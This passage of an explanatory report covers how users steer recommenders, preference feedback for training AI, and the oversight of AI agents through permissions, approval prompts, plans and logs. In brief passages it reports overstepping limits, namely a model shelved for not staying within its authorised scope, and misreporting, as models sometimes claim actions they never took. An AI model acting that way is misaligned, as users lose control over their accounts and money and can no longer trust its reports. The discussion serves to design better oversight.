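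The studies differ in what they measured and whose clicks they studied. Mozilla's volunteers had mixed interests and long viewing histories, while the automated accounts focused on one topic and kept clicking. Repeated clicks probably work where a single click doesn't, but users can't learn this from the button's label. Many users never click the button at all, and in a survey of 300 US adults that accompanied the audit, 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed.

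Newer controls accept requests in ordinary language. In February 2026, Meta's social network Threads began letting people in several countries change their feed for three days by publishing a post that opens with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Users can make requests that no button covers, such as avoiding football results until the weekend, and the time limit makes it clear how long a request lasts. But they still can't see how the system has interpreted their words. A fuller description may not help much. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment on custom feeds, people who rewrote their own descriptions did not clearly prefer the result.

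Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what to suggest, and give reasons for the relative importance of the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the content is ordered.

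The second requirement is probably more useful to most people than the first, because few people read terms and conditions. Even a careful reader might learn only that watch time and likes count for a lot. Article 27 covers the main parameters of the whole system, but a user about to click "Not interested" wants to know what that one click will do. A short, accurate note beside the button, such as "We'll show fewer videos from this channel", would tell them this better than a page of parameters.

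### Letting users correct the interpretation

A system can also show users what it has concluded without explaining the rule. The coding assistant does this when it describes the TODO app before writing it, which is part of what Terry and colleagues call specification alignment. The user can correct the description without knowing how the assistant arrived at it.

Midjourney's "describe" command suggests text prompts based on a picture. A user who can't find the words for a certain grainy evening light can upload a photograph that has it and edit one of the suggested prompts. The prompts may include words the user would never have tried.

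In *"What It Wants Me To Say"* (2023), Liu, Sarkar and colleagues did something similar for spreadsheet users. Their system turned a request into code and then turned the code back into plain-language steps that the user could edit and resubmit. In a study with 24 people, this gave users a better understanding of what the system could do and how to phrase requests than general guidance on phrasing did. The study was small, but whatever its results, the design has the advantage that the steps came from the code the system was going to run. If a language model had instead summarized what it took the user to mean, the summary could have been right while the code was wrong.

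The same approach could have caught the mistake about the van. After a few choices, the system might display "You would rather avoid coins", and the person could say that was wrong without knowing what partial return is. This is easy in the game because its rewards are few and have names. A recommender may represent a user's tastes as hundreds of numbers that don't correspond to everyday words. A readable summary would have to leave a lot out, and the developer would need a way to convert the user's correction into changes to the numbers.

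Frequent confirmation also gets tedious, and GPT-5.2 wasted questions on it in the CoShop benchmark. Terry and colleagues cite the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who recommended that systems use dialogue to resolve uncertainty about what a user intends. A system following this advice would confirm only the interpretations it is unsure of. But it would miss its confident mistakes, and an algorithm with the wrong preference model can be very confident. The regret model assigned a 99% probability to path A and the partial-return model assigned 73% to path B, yet at most one of these models describes any given person.

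### Whether teaching the rule distorts the answers

RLHF is supposed to learn people's preferences. If developers first teach people how to answer, the algorithm may learn what the developers taught instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed how people turn their wants into choices, not the wants themselves. They also considered whether the interventions had only taught people more about the game's points. If so, one group's choices should have fitted both preference models better than the other groups' did. In the main experiments, each group's choices instead fitted its own target model best.

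This is a fair answer to the narrower question, but the experiments could hardly have detected a change in what people wanted, because everyone was given a list of points that defined their preferences. A person comparing two holiday plans has no such list and may be forming a preference while answering. A question about "immediate outcomes" might change what that person cares about as well as how they express it.

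Some participants seem to have given answers they only half believed in. People who had learned partial return in the original game followed it in about three-quarters of their choices, yet their average agreement with it was 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for the regret group. An algorithm that is given the rule people are following can still learn from such answers, but anyone who read them as a record of which paths people liked would be misled.

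A stronger reply is that answers from untrained people aren't neutral either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats human feedback as a kind of survey, in which the result always depends partly on the question. Some of the best evidence comes from a bargaining game.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half knew that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These people rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others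 did. They gave up very little money by doing so, since players received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round.

Participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones from the AI later. In a second experiment with more than 300 people, some participants therefore learned that only others would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI they would face themselves, and more often than people who weren't training one. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results from a further variation in which nobody in the study would face the AI.

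A player who accepts $2 in an ordinary game but rejects it when training an AI may be honestly answering two different questions. The first is whether they would rather have $2 or nothing, and the second is how they think an AI should divide money. So the difference doesn't necessarily mean that knowing about the training distorted people's real preferences. A developer who wants an AI that makes fair proposals may learn more from the second answer, but one who wants to predict what people will accept needs the first.

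Treiman and colleagues told participants that an AI would learn from their choices, but not how, so participants also had to guess what their rejections would teach it. An AI that learned to avoid rejection would make better offers, while one that learned to imitate the participants would reject more offers itself. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would behave differently if they knew the AI's goal, but they didn't test this.

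People may not think through what their actions teach an AI, even when they have the information. In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, in some cases their own. By accepting low offers, they could earn money immediately and also teach the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues think people were following intuition. This is discouraging for designers who hope that stating the learning rule plainly will be enough, because these participants had a financial reason to use what they knew. However, some may have understood the opportunity and found it distasteful.

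Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the original effect may simply reflect people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives.

Clearer rules also help people who want to abuse a system. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users worked this out, and within 16 hours they had trained it to produce racist and sexist posts, so Microsoft shut it down. Well-meaning users could have used the same knowledge to teach it to be polite. Explaining how a click changes a user's own feed carries little risk of this kind, because a user who games that feed mostly affects themselves. The risk is greater when one person's feedback shapes what everyone else receives.

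The effects of training can also persist after they stop being useful. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Participants were later invited back to play again, knowing that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers at the higher rate, which the researchers describe as a habit. Nobody has checked whether lessons in partial return have a similar after-effect. If they do, people who judge paths by the score so far all day at work might become slightly more inclined to judge other things that way, and it would be harder to defend the claim that such training doesn't change what they want.

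## Agents that act on the user's behalf

An agent that misreads a request can do more harm than a music service that misreads a skipped song and plays the wrong music, because the agent can send an email, spend money or delete a folder before its user notices. Suppose the TODO app is finished and its user tells a coding agent, "Put it online." A chat assistant would reply with instructions that the user could check or ignore, but an agent with access to the user's files, web hosting account and saved payment card might immediately publish the app and overwrite the user's old website.

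The user of an agent needs to know which tools it has, which of its changes they can reverse, how to stop it, and what it will do without asking. The answers can differ between steps of the same job. If an agent replaces a website and announces the new one by email, the user can restore the old site from a backup but can't recall the email. A stop button prevents further steps but doesn't undo completed ones, and it only helps if someone is watching the agent work.

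*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sorts twelve communication problems into three groups. Five concern what the agent has to tell the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has caused side effects, and whether it has reached the goal. Three concern what the user has to tell the agent: the goal, the preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time. The other four affect communication in both directions: how the user can verify the agent's behaviour, how to keep that behaviour consistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account.

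Describing an agent's capabilities is harder than describing a chat assistant's. Both succeed unevenly, but an agent also breaks a job into steps and combines its tools, so a list of tools doesn't show everything they can do together. For example, an agent that can read files and publish web pages can publish the user's private files, though neither tool's description would include this.

### Ability, permission and default behaviour

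People can easily confuse three lists: what an agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do, and what it does by default. For the agent with the TODO app, the lists might look like this.

| Action | Able? | Permitted? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the app at a new address | Yes | Yes | Does it without asking |
| Replace the old website | Yes | Yes | Asks first |
| Buy a domain name with the saved card | Yes | No | Leaves it to the user |
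| Put the app in a phone maker's store | No | Yes | Explains that it can't |

Users may confuse what an agent can do with what it is permitted to do. For example, a user may assume that the agent will buy a domain name because it has their payment card. Users may also mistake a default for a rule. A user who has seen the agent ask before replacing a website may conclude that it always will, but the next version might not ask and would still be within its permissions.

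How well a permission protects the user also depends on how the maker enforces it. The agent cannot pay if the software withholds the card number, even if the model attempts a purchase. If the only safeguard is an instruction not to buy anything, the user depends on the model to follow it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", or slackening when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Users want an agent that doesn't give up at the first obstacle, but some obstacles are put there deliberately.

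OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports company claims that are mostly about the quality and efficiency of the model's work, including documents that follow the user's directions more closely. A model that follows directions about a spreadsheet may still enter an account it should stay out of, so a user can't infer much from that claim about whether the model will stay within the scope of a task.

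### Briefing a colleague and briefing an AI

People who use agents a lot already have beliefs about the defaults, which show in the instructions they write. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers to imagine that they were managers with a new team member. Each chose a project that would take a few months, then spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in an order that varied between participants. Participants were told that the AI was competent, built on the latest models, and able to search the internet, write documents and run code.

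The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the human 175. Both kinds gave the project's motivation, goals and milestones. The specifications for the human left open how to do the work and often tried to make the project sound exciting, while those for the AI set a fixed path. All 16 participants specified the AI's outputs in detail, and half told it which sources to use. Many also set rules for when it had to stop and report.

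One participant, planning a home renovation, listed the city departments, local records and social media posts that the AI should consult. He would have left out the list for a human, because he shouldn't hire a professional who didn't already know to contact the planning department. Another told the AI to report daily on what it had learned and what it would do next, and said it could otherwise explore freely. None of the specifications for humans included this permission, because participants assumed a colleague would be free to explore.

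Participants seem to have believed that an AI follows instructions literally and misses their purpose. An engineer worried that if he told it to use a database, it would set up a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that a simple one was enough. Participants also expected it to keep going when it should stop and ask. One compared long-running agents to a Mars rover, which might take 18 minutes to respond to a command that turns out to be wrong.

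Participants had more confidence in how much work an AI could handle. They would give it thousands of files, far more than they would ever give a person, and one participant planned to have several pairs of agents compete to produce the version she liked best. She assumed that the agents' time was free, which may have been easier to believe because she worked at a large technology company that paid for it.

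Nobody gave these specifications to an AI, so the study can't show whether the beliefs were correct or whether the extra 171 words would have improved the work. Writing two versions in one session may also have encouraged participants to make them different. All 16 participants came from the researchers' own institution and had long experience with agents. Beginners might write far less because they trust the agent more or haven't yet seen one go wrong.

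A written check-in rule such as "wait for my approval" works only if the model follows it, and a model that doesn't reliably stay within its scope may not wait. Software that pauses the agent until the user approves would enforce the rule whatever the model did.

### Plans and test runs

Many agents can show a plan before they act. If a user asks an agent to put a TODO app on their website, the plan might list uploading the files, replacing the current home page and emailing the user a link. A user who reads this can save a copy of the old website first, provided they understand that "replacing" means its pages will disappear.

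*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent that planned and then carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people were suitably involved in carrying it out. But plausible plans could also win trust they didn't deserve. A plan can easily be well written but wrong, much like the tidy-looking code that raised a model's confidence in its own failed solution.

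Petridis and colleagues propose a test run, in which the agent first does a small version of the whole job. An agent asked for a literature review might start with one that covers only a few papers. If it can't open an important library, the user finds out before the agent spends hours working around the gap. Recognising a problem when it appears is easier than imagining every problem in advance. The researchers have not tested the idea. A test run also needs a safe place to run. An agent building a TODO app could publish it at a private address, but there is no small, harmless version of emailing every customer.

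### Approval requests

An approval request stops the agent until the user agrees to a particular step, but it protects users only if they read it. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. It does mean that an attentive user would usually find nothing wrong, and people who rarely find a problem tend to stop looking, which designers call approval fatigue.

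A simple calculation shows why trivial requests do harm. Let *p* be the chance that the user would object to an action if they understood it, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *r* the chance that they notice the problem when asked, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to email 500 customers, there is a 2% chance that the message is wrong, and a wrong message would take 600 minutes to sort out. If the user catches 90% of such errors, asking for approval saves 10.8 minutes on average. If the user has become so used to clicking "yes" that they catch only 10%, it saves 1.2 minutes. Asking before deleting a temporary file that takes one minute to recreate saves almost nothing, however attentive the user is, and it reinforces the habit of clicking "yes" without checking. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody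 knows exactly how likely an error is or how likely the user is to catch it, but a designer can often tell that a mistaken mass email would do more harm than a mistakenly deleted temporary file.

The participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* wanted to control the AI without constantly managing it. Some also hoped that check-ins would slow the AI down enough for them to keep up with it. It is better for an agent to check in at milestones and when something is really unclear than at every file edit.

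### Preferences about being asked

People differ in how often they want an agent to consult them. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such preferences as 31 settings of 14 attributes, including these:

| Attribute | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Ask before every action; ask once for a related group; never ask |
| Tool transparency | Explain the choice of tool; mention it briefly; say nothing |
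| Parameter transparency | Show the exact values and reasons; show the main values; show none |
| Switching tools after a failure | Ask first; switch automatically |
| Partial failure | Stop; carry on with the remaining tasks |

For the TODO app, the parameters would include the web address and the name of the folder to upload. A user may want to see these without wanting to approve them, so PrefIx treats transparency and confirmation separately.

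To test whether agents respect the settings, PrefIx makes communication a kind of tool call. An agent calls one tool to explain a step without stopping, and another to ask a question, after which it must wait for an answer. The record shows when the agent explained, asked or acted, so the researchers can compare that sequence with the one a given preference calls for.

A language model played the user. It was given one preference, which it had to express through its behaviour without stating it, for example by growing impatient with confirmations. The study tested four agents, both with general instructions alone and with an added earlier conversation from which the agent could infer the preference. The agent's own model and other models then rated the interaction from 1 to 5.

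| Agent | Fit with preference, no history | Fit with preference, with history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.14 | 4.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.21 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.98 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

The history may not account for all of the improvement. The instructions that came with it also warned agents that they would lose marks for unnecessary explanations and requests, while the general instructions penalised only missing ones, so agents without the history had a reason to ask too much. The human check on the ratings was small, with five volunteers scoring 20 interactions. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show whether real people read what they approve.

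PrefIx also gives each simulated user a single setting for all actions, so "never ask" applies to every one. A real person may be happy for an agent to edit files silently and still want to approve every payment. If the agent learns from their impatience over file edits that they dislike being asked, it could also stop asking before charging their card. Impatience is evidence of the default a user would like, but it doesn't give the agent permission to act.

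### Permission settings

Permission settings let the user decide once instead of at every step. They might allow the agent to edit anything in a particular folder, make it ask before publishing, and block payments. If the software enforces these limits, the agent needs fewer approvals, and the remaining ones are more likely to matter.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a reasonable way to supervise code that they can restore but a poor way to supervise payments. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, which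 would make the remaining experienced users a more trusting group.

People may not have understood the choices that these figures record. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) interviewed 21 people about what happens when a chatbot uses plugins, which connect it to other services, and found four mental models. Data passed directly from the chatbot to the plugin in only one of them. In another, the chatbot collected the user's details for a hotel booking and passed them to its parent company, which completed the booking. Someone who thinks this way could read "Allow access to the hotel plugin" and not realise that they were agreeing to share their details with another business. A setting should name the tool, the data and who receives the data.

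### Action logs

After the agent finishes, a log can show what it did. The user with the TODO app could use the log to find out that the agent replaced the home page and where it put the old one. The log should come from the software that runs the tools, because models sometimes report actions they never took. A summary written by the model is easier to read, but the user needs to be able to check it against the log.

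Users may not open the details an agent provides about its logic, even when they want them. Brachman and colleagues, in *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, studied 24 employees of a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to search for information. According to the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 16 of them wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it provided. Of the 24 participants, 17 described the chatbot in terms of search, and nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length, and they were often confident in wrong answers.

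The participants particularly wanted to know how the chatbot found its sources and which it prioritized. The researchers recommend showing which sources the system checked and which it used in the answer. An agent's log could similarly separate the files the agent opened from those it changed. The list of changed files is usually shorter, and a user needs it when something has gone missing.

The chatbot in this study only searched for information, so a wrong answer did no damage until someone relied on it. People might read more carefully when an agent has spent their money. Or they might open the log only after a problem appears, when it can help them repair the damage but not prevent it. If a change can't be reversed, the user needs the important information before the agent acts, in a request they still have the patience to read.
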